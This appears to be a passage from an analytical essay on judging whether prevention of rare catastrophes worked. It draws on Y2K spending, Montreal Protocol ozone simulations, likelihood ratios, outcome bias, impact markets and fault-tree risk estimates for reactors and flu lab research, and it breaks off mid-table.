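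Governments and firms spent heavily on Y2K repairs. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a Commerce Department estimate of about $100 billion for the United States, and other estimates as high as $225 billion for the country and $500 billion for the world. Very little happened on 1 January 2000. American authorities paid some Medicare claims late, a few card companies billed customers twice, a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The committee counted hundreds of such faults but no serious disruption.

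The economist John Quiggin argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the danger from the Y2K bug was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) used differences between countries, with Italy as the main example, to argue that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had achieved nothing. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated months before the new year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs inadequate. In November, a British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy came through about as well as the countries that had spent billions, as did small firms and schools in the English-speaking world that had not prepared.

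Quiggin argues that it would have been better to repair the few systems that had to keep running and "fix on failure" everywhere else, which means repairing systems only after they broke. Businesses were already doing this on a large scale. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of American companies said they had experienced Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

How far we can trust a comparison between countries depends on why their spending differed. Quiggin attributes the heavy spending of English-speaking countries to a shared press, which spread American warnings within days, and to legal systems in which firms could expect lawsuits if they ignored a known risk. Neither has much to do with how fragile a country's computers were. If Quiggin is right about the causes, the selection term should be fairly small, and the comparison resembles an experiment. But spending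 did not divide neatly between English-speaking countries and the rest. The Senate committee notes that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands spent about as much per person as the United States.

One objection is that Italy had fewer computers and so had less to lose. The United States had a quarter of the world's computer assets, and the committee reports the view that its systems were also more interconnected. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. If anything, the usual account of the bug implied that countries still running old mainframes should have suffered most.

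The committee, which had spent nearly two years urging Americans to prepare, judged the $100 billion justified. It admitted surprise at how well other countries had done and offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how automated or well prepared those countries were. Many countries had made repairs in the last two months of 1999, using lessons and tools from countries that had started earlier, or had set their clocks back. Multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Countries that started too late for repairs had made contingency plans, such as running equipment by hand and keeping extra staff on duty, and these had worked better than expected.

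Italy may not have been an untreated case. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, reports that when the country's Y2K coordinator began calling the main utilities, they said they had already fixed the problem. Umpleby thinks multinationals had probably worked with the utilities and other key businesses without anyone telling the government. If so, treating Italy as unprepared understates what preparation achieved, just as a vaccine trial understates the vaccine's effect when it counts people vaccinated elsewhere as unvaccinated. However, this account comes from a conference of people who had run Y2K programmes, and they had reason to believe that their work had mattered.

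The outcomes are uncertain too. The committee found that 32 countries, including Germany, Canada and Australia, had reported no incidents to the international coordination centre, although reliable news services had reported many. Companies and governments had no incentive to publicise faults they could fix quietly. Under-reporting could have hidden a thousand payroll errors in Italy, but probably not a national blackout. The night was also less demanding than an ordinary working day. Umpleby mentions a report that electricity use fell to a third of normal because so much equipment had been switched off. Some power equipment did fail, but demand was so low that other plants could cover for it.

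### What Italy can and cannot tell us

Even perfect records from Italy would not show whether the worldwide effort was worthwhile, because one country's repairs protected others. An article in The Conversation argues, as its main reply to the sceptics, that software patches went out worldwide, so people who prepared also protected people who didn't. Statisticians call this interference between units, and it means that a simple comparison between countries cannot show what would have happened without the repairs.

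Let $H(a,b)$ be the harm to a country, where $a$ is 1 if the country itself prepares and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is 1 or 0 according to whether the rest of the world prepares. The harm averted by everyone's preparation is

$$H(0,0) - H(1,1) = [H(0,1) - H(1,1)] + [H(0,0) - H(0,1)]$$

The first bracket is the gap between an unprepared and a prepared country when the rest of the world has prepared, which Italy helps us estimate. The second is the protection an unprepared country gets from other countries' preparation. Nobody observed $H(0,0)$, because no country went through the date change in a world where nobody had prepared. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters.

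| | Nobody prepares, $H(0,0)$ | Only the others prepare, $H(0,1)$ | Everyone prepares, $H(1,1)$ | Observable gap | Total averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous bug | 100 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 96 |
| Minor bug | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Italy and the United States would look exactly the same under both rows, although the worldwide effort averts 48 times as much harm in the first. (A quiet night is also what we would expect both from a harmless bug and from a successful repair.)

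Quiggin considers the reply that unprepared countries had "piggybacked" on American work, but finds it inconsistent with the claim that engineers had to check vast numbers of devices one by one. Umpleby's account largely answers this objection. Much of the work was finding out which devices were vulnerable, and the organisations that started early published their findings, so late starters could go straight to the faulty equipment. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern, which balance loads in power grids, water networks and pipelines, so a fix from one of them could help customers in many countries.

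Quiggin's second reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that if piggybacking worked, Australia should perhaps have done it too. This seems right for a single country deciding in 1999, because the first bracket was apparently small. But it doesn't tell us what all countries should have done together, since somebody had to find the faults first.

Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had to handle 2000 dates early. Quiggin cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. By the rule of three, the expected number for 1999 could still have been as high as three, and if those were 35% of the total, we would expect up to about six more. This record was a good reason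 to stop spending on accounting software in mid-1999. But organisations had already repaired many systems by then, so the lack of failures doesn't show that the earlier repairs were unnecessary. It is also weak evidence about embedded chips, whose failures Gartner expected to peak at the new year.

The date would come only once, but there were huge numbers of those chips, and engineers could test them by setting their clocks forward. According to the Senate committee, projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the failure rate at 2–3%. Analysis of tests from the last quarter of 1999 lowered the estimate to 0.001%. These tests are more informative than anything from Italy, because the failure rate of an unrepaired chip doesn't depend on what other countries have done. They bear directly on $H(0,0)$, and they suggest that the most frightening part of the forecast was too high by a factor of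 2,000 or more. A low failure rate doesn't completely rule out a disaster, since a few of the failing chips might be in critical places.

The committee and Quiggin are partly answering different questions. The committee asks whether the spending was reasonable given the testimony of 1998 and early 1999, when experts still expected 2–3% of chips to fail. Quiggin asks mainly what the spending achieved. A decision can be reasonable and still avert little. Quiggin also says the evidence was decisive by mid-1999, which is plausible for accounting software but too early for chips if the informative tests came in the last quarter of that year. The evidence supports Quiggin's view that rich countries overspent, especially in the later stages and on systems that could safely break. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the world could have ignored the bug. Nobody has a good estimate of the total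 harm averted, and few people tried to make one. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but the official account of its programme was 17 pages long and contained no cost-benefit analysis.

### Simulating a world without the Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer allows no such comparison, because all countries share one atmosphere. The layer absorbs ultraviolet (UV) light, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone. Governments agreed to limit these chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later amendments phased most of them out. CFCs last long enough to spread around the world from wherever they are released. A country that stayed out of the treaty would therefore have had almost the same ozone overhead as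 neighbours that joined, so it could not have served as a comparison group.

Atmospheric scientists simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) assumed that production of these chemicals would have grown by 3% a year without regulation. Its model calculated how the chemicals would destroy ozone, how the loss would change temperatures and winds, and how those changes would in turn affect the ozone.

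In this "world avoided", 17% of the world's 1980 ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Polar losses, which are seasonal today, last all year. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower part of the layer holds steady until about 2053, then falls to almost nothing within five years because the air there has cooled enough for the chemistry of the Antarctic ozone hole to begin. By 2060, summer levels of the UV that causes sunburn have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

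A model can produce a collapse like this only if it lets ozone and climate affect each other. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* uses a simpler model that calculates the chemistry but cannot simulate how ozone loss changes the climate. This limitation matters less for estimating benefits already achieved than for a simulation that runs to 2065.

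The last step is from UV to disease. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates that the treaty will prevent 432 million cases of keratinocyte cancer, the common and usually curable kind of skin cancer, and 11 million cases of melanoma. Both figures are for people in the United States born between 1890 and 2100. *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion*, a 2020 update from a United Nations panel, also reports the EPA's estimate of 2.3 million deaths prevented. The benefit is therefore almost 200 times larger when counted in cases than in deaths.

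These totals depend on assumptions about people as well as the atmosphere. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out that the EPA's model holds sun exposure, cancer screening and the mix of skin types constant. In a world with twice as much sunburning UV, many people would presumably stay indoors at noon, which would prevent some of the cancers but would itself be a loss.

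The 3% growth rate matters even more. Compounded from 1987 to 2065, it multiplies production by 10, whereas 1% growth would only slightly more than double it. Governments probably wouldn't have let production grow for 78 years while the damage became obvious. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The simulation compares the treaty with no regulation ever, but comparing it with a weaker or later agreement might give a fairer estimate of the treaty's own effect. We can't determine from atmospheric chemistry which of these would have happened.

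### Why scientists trust the simulation

Nobody can observe the world avoided, so the evidence for it has to be indirect. For example, chemists can measure in the laboratory how quickly chlorine destroys ozone. Newman and colleagues cite laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and modelling studies as the basis for the link between CFCs and ozone loss.

Simulations can also be checked against ground-level measurements. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, McKenzie and colleagues compared UV readings from 17 sites between the Arctic and the South Pole with two model runs, one assuming that countries would comply with the treaty and the other that emissions would continue without regulation. From 1996 to 2018, measured UV rose or fell by less than 10% a decade in Antarctica, and trends elsewhere could not be distinguished from zero. These trends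 matched the run with the treaty. In the run without it, UV increased at latitudes below 50 degrees.

Only the run with the treaty could be checked, so the match does not confirm the simulation of the world avoided. It does increase our confidence in the calculations common to both runs, because a failed match would have been strong evidence against the model. But it is a weaker test of how those calculations perform with far more chlorine in the air than anyone has measured. The simulated loss of 17% by 2020 is therefore more trustworthy than the 67% by 2065.

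The ozone layer provides a continuing but slow test of the treaty, because the hole varies with the weather from year to year. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reports that the 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. A year later the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, the largest in a decade, though long-term recovery remained on track, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). An evaluator with data from only one of those years could have judged the treaty a success or a failure, depending on the year.

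International assessments combine the evidence on ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 assessment, as summarised in Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*, projected that if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

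### The hole that the models missed

Models in the same field failed seriously before 1985. They predicted that CFCs would deplete ozone gradually, and none predicted that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica would vanish every spring. Researchers in Antarctica reported the hole in 1985, based on measurements. Instruments had recorded the low values earlier, but scientists had taken them for errors, partly because nobody expected values so low.

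The early models included reactions between gases but left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles that form only in extreme cold. These surface reactions convert chlorine from harmless compounds into forms that destroy ozone rapidly once the sun returns in spring. Varying the reaction rates slightly would not have revealed the problem, because the models did not include them at all. An error range calculated from a model covers only uncertainty about what the model includes, so any estimate also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

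A pre-1985 model of the world avoided, run to 2065, would also have missed the tropical collapse of the 2050s, which depends on this kind of chemistry, and so would have underestimated the benefit of a treaty. The damage appeared first over an almost uninhabited continent, decades before it could have become severe elsewhere, which let scientists find the mistake and add the missing reactions to their models. With a one-shot catastrophe, the first sign of a missing process might be the catastrophe itself.

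### When a model can replace a comparison group

The ozone simulations are convincing because researchers could check most of the steps without waiting for the disaster to happen. They established the reactions in the laboratory and measured ozone and UV from satellites and ground stations. A model is not as convincing if the only evidence for it is that it gives a plausible account of a catastrophe nobody has seen.

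The model should also reproduce measurements from the world that did get the intervention, including ones that could have contradicted it. Even then, it becomes less reliable as the simulated world moves away from tested conditions. Observations of an extreme process somewhere can extend the range of conditions over which the model is credible, as those of the Antarctic ozone hole do for the simulated ozone collapse over the tropics.

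Human decisions are harder to model than chemistry, so a counterfactual is easier to estimate when it depends on them at only a few points. In the ozone case, most of them can be summarised as a growth rate for emissions and some assumptions about sunbathing. An evaluator can rerun the calculation with 1% growth instead of 3% and see how the answer changes. This would be much harder if every step depended on how people or organisations reacted to the previous one.

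Asteroid deflection meets these conditions well. Astronomers can calculate where an asteroid will go without intervention, and they constantly check such calculations against observations of other asteroids. Engineers have also tested the intervention. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and shortened its orbital period by about half an hour. If a mission ever diverted an asteroid from a collision course, we could be confident that it had averted an impact, even without a second Earth for comparison. Nuclear war meets the conditions only in part. Physicists can model blast and fallout, but they can't calculate whether a treaty would prevent a war, because that depends on what a few leaders would decide in a crisis.

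In this respect, advanced AI is closer to nuclear war than to asteroids. Researchers can train many copies of a system with and without a safety measure and compare how they behave. This gives them a real comparison group for those systems. But to estimate whether the measure averted a catastrophe, they would need to know how more capable systems would have behaved without it in situations where they could do irreversible damage. No established theory lets them predict this from the test results in the way that reaction rates let chemists predict ozone loss from CFC emissions. A process that begins only at high capability could be absent from every test, just as the reactions on polar clouds were absent from the early ozone models.

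## Why the absence of a catastrophe says little about whether prevention worked

People who can't calculate what a safeguard prevented often point out that nothing has gone wrong since it was introduced. A likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is by comparing the chance of seeing no catastrophe if the safeguard worked with the chance of seeing none if it did nothing.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in the next decade, and a programme either cuts that to 5% or makes no difference. The world gets through the decade with probability 95% if the programme works and 90% if it doesn't. For someone who began with a 50% belief that it works, survival has this effect:

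$$\frac{0.95}{0.90} = 1.06 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} = 51.4\%$$

Even a programme that removed the risk entirely would only raise the ratio to 1/0.90, or 1.11, and the belief to 52.6%. Survival can be strong evidence for prevention only if disaster would otherwise have been very likely. For a single survival to give a ratio of 20 to 1, the original risk would have to be at least 95%.

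### How long we would have to wait

Evidence from survival accumulates, so we could wait for more of it. Suppose the risk is 1% a year without the programme and 0.5% with it. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, and the number of years needed to reach 20 to 1 is

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\ln(0.995/0.99)} \approx 595$$

If the risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a perfect programme would need 298 years without one before there was good evidence that it worked, and a programme that halves the risk would need 595 years. If the risk is 0.1% a year, a programme that halves it would need about 6,000 years. Even when a programme cuts the risk from 1% to 0.5% a year, the chance of going 595 years without a catastrophe is 5%, so one would probably happen before anyone had good evidence that the programme works.

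A trial of a vaccine that halves the risk of illness needs only about 50 cases to reach the same ratio, because each case is evidence for or against the vaccine, depending on which group it occurs in. Moderna's trial recorded 196 cases in a few months.

Historians and statisticians face a milder version of this problem with war. There have been relatively few large wars since 1945, and people have credited this "long peace" to nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated future wars starting at the historical rate of one every 1.91 years on average. It found that the peace would have to last about another 100 years after its data end in 2003 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

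*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reached a similar conclusion about the largest wars. Wars with more than 5 million casualties have come about 93 years apart on average, so 60 years without one is far too short to show that the risk has fallen. If such wars start at random at that rate, there is a 52% chance of a 60-year gap. If something after 1945 had halved the rate, the chance would be 72%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Wars are a favourable case for this kind of test because many have occurred and people survived to record them.

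### The evidence that nobody could use

A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than survival. In the ten-year example, the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the programme works and 10% if it doesn't, so a catastrophe would be 2-to-1 evidence against the programme. Our belief that it works would fall from 50% to 33%. If the yearly risk is 0.5% when the programme works and 1% when it doesn't, one catastrophe would cancel the evidence from about 138 quiet years.

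Before the decade starts, there is a 92.5% chance that confidence in the programme will rise to 51.4% and a 7.5% chance that it will fall to 33.3%, which averages out at the original 50%. Researchers in a vaccine trial can act on good or bad results, but after a one-shot catastrophe nobody can act on the bad result. Everyone still around to check has therefore become slightly more confident in the programme, even if it does nothing. This increase is justified as long as it is no larger than the ratio allows.

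Some people conclude that survival is no evidence at all. Cold Button Issues' *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* argues this about predictions of the end of the world, all of which have failed so far. This is the anthropic shadow argument again, and Thomas's reply applies here too.

If survival does count as evidence, how strongly it counts against a forecast of catastrophe depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Survival refutes a forecaster who was certain of catastrophe, but it is only weak evidence against one who put the chance at 10%.

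### Two ways to misread a quiet period

The comparison so far assumes that the threat was real, but people also disagree about that. The table starts with equal belief in three hypotheses and shows how survival changes belief in each, first for a feared risk of 10% and then for one of 90%.

| Hypothesis | Before | After survival, feared risk 10% | After survival, feared risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
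| The threat was real and the programme cut it to 5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.3% |
| The threat was real and the programme did nothing | 33.3% | 31.6% | 4.9% |
| There was never a threat | 33.3% | 35.1% | 48.8% |

If the feared chance of catastrophe without a prevention programme was 10%, survival barely changes the probability that the programme prevented harm. If it was 90%, survival makes it very unlikely that the threat was real and the programme useless, but it doesn't show whether the programme worked or the threat was a false alarm. After Y2K, people disagreed about which of these two explanations was right.

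The preparedness paradox is the tendency for successful prevention to make the danger look as if it was never serious. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh noted that people no longer talk about acid rain or the ozone hole, and suggested that neither had ever been worth worrying about. We can answer him on ozone with chemistry and measurements. Without that kind of evidence, a sceptic can reasonably become slightly more sceptical after a quiet decade (from 33.3% to 35.1% in the table), but would be wrong to treat the quiet as proof.

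This error can be dangerous as well as unfair to the people who did the work. When levees keep a floodplain dry for years, people come to think it is safe and build houses there that the next big flood will destroy. If a harm recurs often, people eventually discover the mistake. A health department that stopped vaccinating against measles would soon see cases again, but a government that cancelled its protection against a 1% yearly risk of extinction would most likely see no catastrophe for decades, and would save money every year.

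The opposite error is to credit the programme for the absence of a catastrophe. If the risk is 1% a year, a programme that has no effect still has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one. Such a record gives little support to either the programme's defenders or its critics.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Even people who know the odds tend to judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded and −0.05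 when told that the man had died.

Across seven such pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no and one was unsure. The seven who said no still showed the bias.

A physician might know things that a written description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also took into account what would have happened otherwise. When he took the $200, they rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

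*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online. The students in 1988 had seen both versions and often remembered their earlier answers, so this time each person saw only one. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect was large, about 1.1 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The study used only one scenario. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether success raises the rating or failure lowers it.

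Few of these participants shared the students' view that outcomes are irrelevant. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they gave average answers above 4 on a scale where 5 means "definitely yes". Only 44 people said they shouldn't, and even they rated the successful decision higher, at 1.71 against 0.96. So most people may judge decisions by their results partly by mistake and partly because they think they should.

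An outcome is sometimes evidence about the quality of a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that when we have no other way of learning what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome can be a clue that they knew about a danger and ignored it. Outcomes can also improve our estimate of the odds, but only for later decisions of the same kind. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent approach to when an outcome is evidence about the original risk or the quality of the decision. The likelihood ratio is a reasonable standard because it measures how much an outcome should change our beliefs, and they shouldn't change much when a 10% risk doesn't materialise.

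These experiments concern individual patients and small bets, and officials with time and expert advice may do better. But if voters judge officials as these participants judged physicians, officials have little incentive to pay for prevention. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening within a decade, an official who refuses to pay for protection has a 90% chance of appearing to have saved money. Paying to halve the risk raises the chance that nothing happens to 95%, and if nothing happens, critics can call the money wasted.

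### Paying for prevention after the fact

Some funders have proposed paying for good work once its results are known. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes markets in which investors fund a charitable project in exchange for shares in its "impact", and a foundation buys the shares if the project succeeds. For example, investors might put $1 million into a plan to rid Senegal of malaria and receive $5 million if it works. The foundation then has to recognise which projects worked instead of predicting which ones will.

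Success in preventing a catastrophe is hard to recognise. Astral Codex Ten asks how anyone would put a figure on lobbying against pandemics if a pandemic "quietly fails to happen". Suppose a funder promises to pay $1 million in ten years to every group that worked on preventing a catastrophe, provided it hasn't happened by then. If the risk starts at 10%, a group that achieves nothing has an expected payout of $900,000. A group that cuts the risk to 5% has an expected payout of $950,000, and one that accidentally raises it to 15% still has an expected payout of $850,000.

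Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, identify a more general problem. Shares in a project that did enormous harm are worth nothing, the same as shares in a project that had no effect. Investors therefore gain from the good outcomes and ignore how bad the bad ones are. In Astral Codex Ten's illustration, the malaria project also has a 25% chance of terrible side effects that cost $100 million:

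$$\text{Investors' expected return: } 0.75 \times 5 = \$3.75\text{ million}$$

$$\text{Expected value to the world: } 0.75 \times 5 - 0.25 \times 100 = -\$21.25\text{ million}$$

Investors would more than triple their money on average by backing a project that nobody should start. Several commenters on Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's essay object that ordinary companies have a similar incentive, because limited liability also caps what investors can lose. Cotton-Barratt replies that a start-up usually grows if it does good and stops if it does harm, and that people it injures can sue. The worry is greatest for projects whose effects last even if the project stops.

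One commenter suggests making projects post collateral, which the funder would destroy if the project proved harmful. Others prefer compulsory insurance. Both could work for harms that people survive and can trace to a project, but not for extinction, because no one would be left to collect and the investors would have no use for the money. Betting against bad projects doesn't help either. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of looking like a success worth $1 million, its shares are worth $100,000, and anyone who bets on a lower price loses money on average.

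The main proposed remedy is for funders to pay for the value that was reasonable to expect beforehand, if that is less than the value of what happened. Under this rule, the malaria project earns nothing even if it goes well, so investors have no reason to back it. The rule is right in principle, but a funder who applies it after a success has to ignore that success, which people find difficult.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested the effect of hindsight with a legal case about a city that could hire bridge tenders as a precaution against winter flooding. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of people who judged the question in advance thought the city should hire them, compared with 56.9% of people who judged it after a flood. The second figure combines two groups, one of which had received special instructions to counter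 hindsight. A funder looking back on a successful gamble could make the same mistake in the other direction and remember the odds as better than they were.

Funders also see a biased selection of projects. *Dawn's (Denis's) Intellectual Turing Test Red-Teaming Impact Markets* presents an imaginary argument between Dawn, who was building such a market, and a critic. The critic points out that people could run many risky projects and submit only those that went well. (The real critic did not endorse the wording.) Dawn's suggested remedies include registering projects in advance and paying people to expose bad ones. But one careful funder can't protect a whole market. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt note that the price of a share depends on the most that any future buyer will pay, so a single careless buyer can make a reckless project profitable.

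The team behind one of these markets replied that prize contests have long rewarded results, often regardless of whether the attempt was wise, and don't seem to cause catastrophes routinely. This record is some evidence against frequent disasters but little evidence about rare ones.

Impact markets have remained small. Manifund, a funding platform that set out to establish them, reports in *what happened to impact markets* (2026) that its small-scale tests "didn't pan out" because the complication wasn't worth it for small sums. Manifund still considers impact markets the best system it knows for coordinating philanthropy at scale.

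A funder could make the rule workable if people with no stake in a project wrote down its expected benefits and harms before it started, and the funder later paid on the basis of that record. This would deal with hindsight and the selective submission of successes. But someone would again have to evaluate every project in advance, which would remove much of the advantage of retrospective payment. Astral Codex Ten accepts this drawback because spotting a project's possible dangers is probably easier than predicting whether it will succeed. That may be true of a malaria programme, but for a project meant to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe, the evaluators would still need to estimate how likely the catastrophe was and how much the project could reduce that probability.

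## Building the probability from steps that have happened before

To value a project in advance, an evaluator needs the probability of the catastrophe both with the project and without it. Sometimes the evaluator can get both by breaking the catastrophe into steps. A nuclear plant may never have melted down, but its generators have failed to start and its staff have made mistakes, and engineers have records of how often. If a meltdown requires several such failures, its probability is the product of their probabilities, provided that each is the chance of that failure given that all the earlier ones have happened.

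Beard and colleagues list this approach among the methods for estimating the risk of unprecedented events. One of their examples breaks a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis into four steps, each more common than the war itself.

### From small failures to a meltdown

Engineers use two kinds of diagram to find the steps. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. When a disaster needs all of several failures, we multiply their probabilities. When any one of several paths is enough and the paths are independent, the probability is

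$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

which is close to the sum of the $p$'s when they are all small.

Here is a reactor with invented numbers and only two paths to a meltdown.

| First event | What else must fail | Calculation | Meltdowns per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grid loses power (1 in 10 a year) | Both backup generators (1 in 50 each), then the attempt to restore power in time (1 in 10) | 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 | 4 |
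| A large cooling pipe breaks (1 in 1,000 a year) | Emergency cooling (1 in 100) | 0.001 × 0.01 | 10 |

The total is 14 per million years, or about 1 in 71,000 a year. To value a safeguard, we change its step and recalculate the total. A third generator as reliable as the other two would cut the first path by 98%, from 4 to 0.08, but the total by only 28%. Halving the failure rate of the emergency cooling would cut the total by 36%. In a fleet of 400 such reactors, the third generator would avert one meltdown about every 640 years. Nobody could confirm that by watching the reactors, but we can check most of the inputs, because operators test generators regularly and keep records of power cuts. Where there are no records, analysts rely on expert judgement.

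*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one core melt. There have been three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, not counting partial melting in a few small early reactors. If the predicted rate were right, there would be an 8% chance of three or more accidents. The estimate therefore looks too low, perhaps by a factor of three, but the record doesn't rule it out. The comparison is also a little unfair, because WASH-1400 analysed two American designs and Chernobyl's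 was very different. The United States has had one of the three accidents, and the study's rate would predict about a quarter of one there.

An error of a factor of three or four is good for a forecast made before any of these accidents. Accidents are still too rare for a precise check, which is one reason the American regulator later began to study near misses too.

The number of damaged reactors fits the prediction less well. Those three accidents melted five cores, and if each melt were an independent event, the chance of five or more would be only 0.4%. But three of the five were at Fukushima, where a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

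### One cause that defeats every safeguard

A common cause is one event that defeats several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did. Even an unlikely one can make up nearly all of the risk. Suppose a disaster requires four safeguards to fail and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. Now add a 1% chance of an event that defeats all four:

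$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1^4 = 0.0101$$

The probability is now about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times higher. Testing the safeguards one at a time would barely show the difference, because each would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%. The problem appears only when we measure how often a safeguard fails after others have failed. The second fails in 18% of cases where the first has failed, the third in 55% of cases where the first two have, and the fourth in 92% of cases where the first three have. Multiplying 10.9%, 18%, 55% and 92% gives the right probability, while multiplying the failure rates from four separate tests gives one that is far too low.

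A project that cuts one safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 5% would halve the risk if the failures were independent. With the common cause, the risk falls from 1.0099% to 1.00495%, a relative reduction of about 0.5%.

In absolute terms, though, the two answers nearly agree, since the project removes about 0.005 percentage points of risk in either model. Evaluators go badly wrong when they combine the independent model with an estimate of the total risk from another source. If they believe the total is 1% and accept the model's result that the project halves it, they will credit the project with removing 0.5 percentage points, which is a hundred times too much. Relying on the independent model also misdirects effort, because it omits the common cause, and halving the chance of that cause would cut the total risk by nearly half.

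### Two estimates of one flu risk

A dispute about bird flu research shows how much the answer can depend on such choices. Laboratories in several countries have altered influenza viruses, including the H5N1 bird flu, so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The researchers wanted to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, but critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start one.

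Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, split the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic into two steps: a laboratory worker becomes infected, and the infection then spreads out of control. American laboratories reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years under the relevant safety conditions between 2004 and 2010, a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of the second step at 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a yearly risk of 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory, or between one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years and one in about 830.

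Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, answered in 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same two steps and the same accident reports, and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once every 33 billion years. Beard and colleagues cite the two estimates as an example of one simple model producing probabilities that differ by a factor of more than ten million.

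The table separates the gap into the changes that Fouchier made.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses: none, treated as fewer than one, instead of four | 4 | Accident reports |
| Count per person, for a laboratory of ten people | 3.4 | Accident reports |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
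| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy in studies |
| Vaccinated and treated staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

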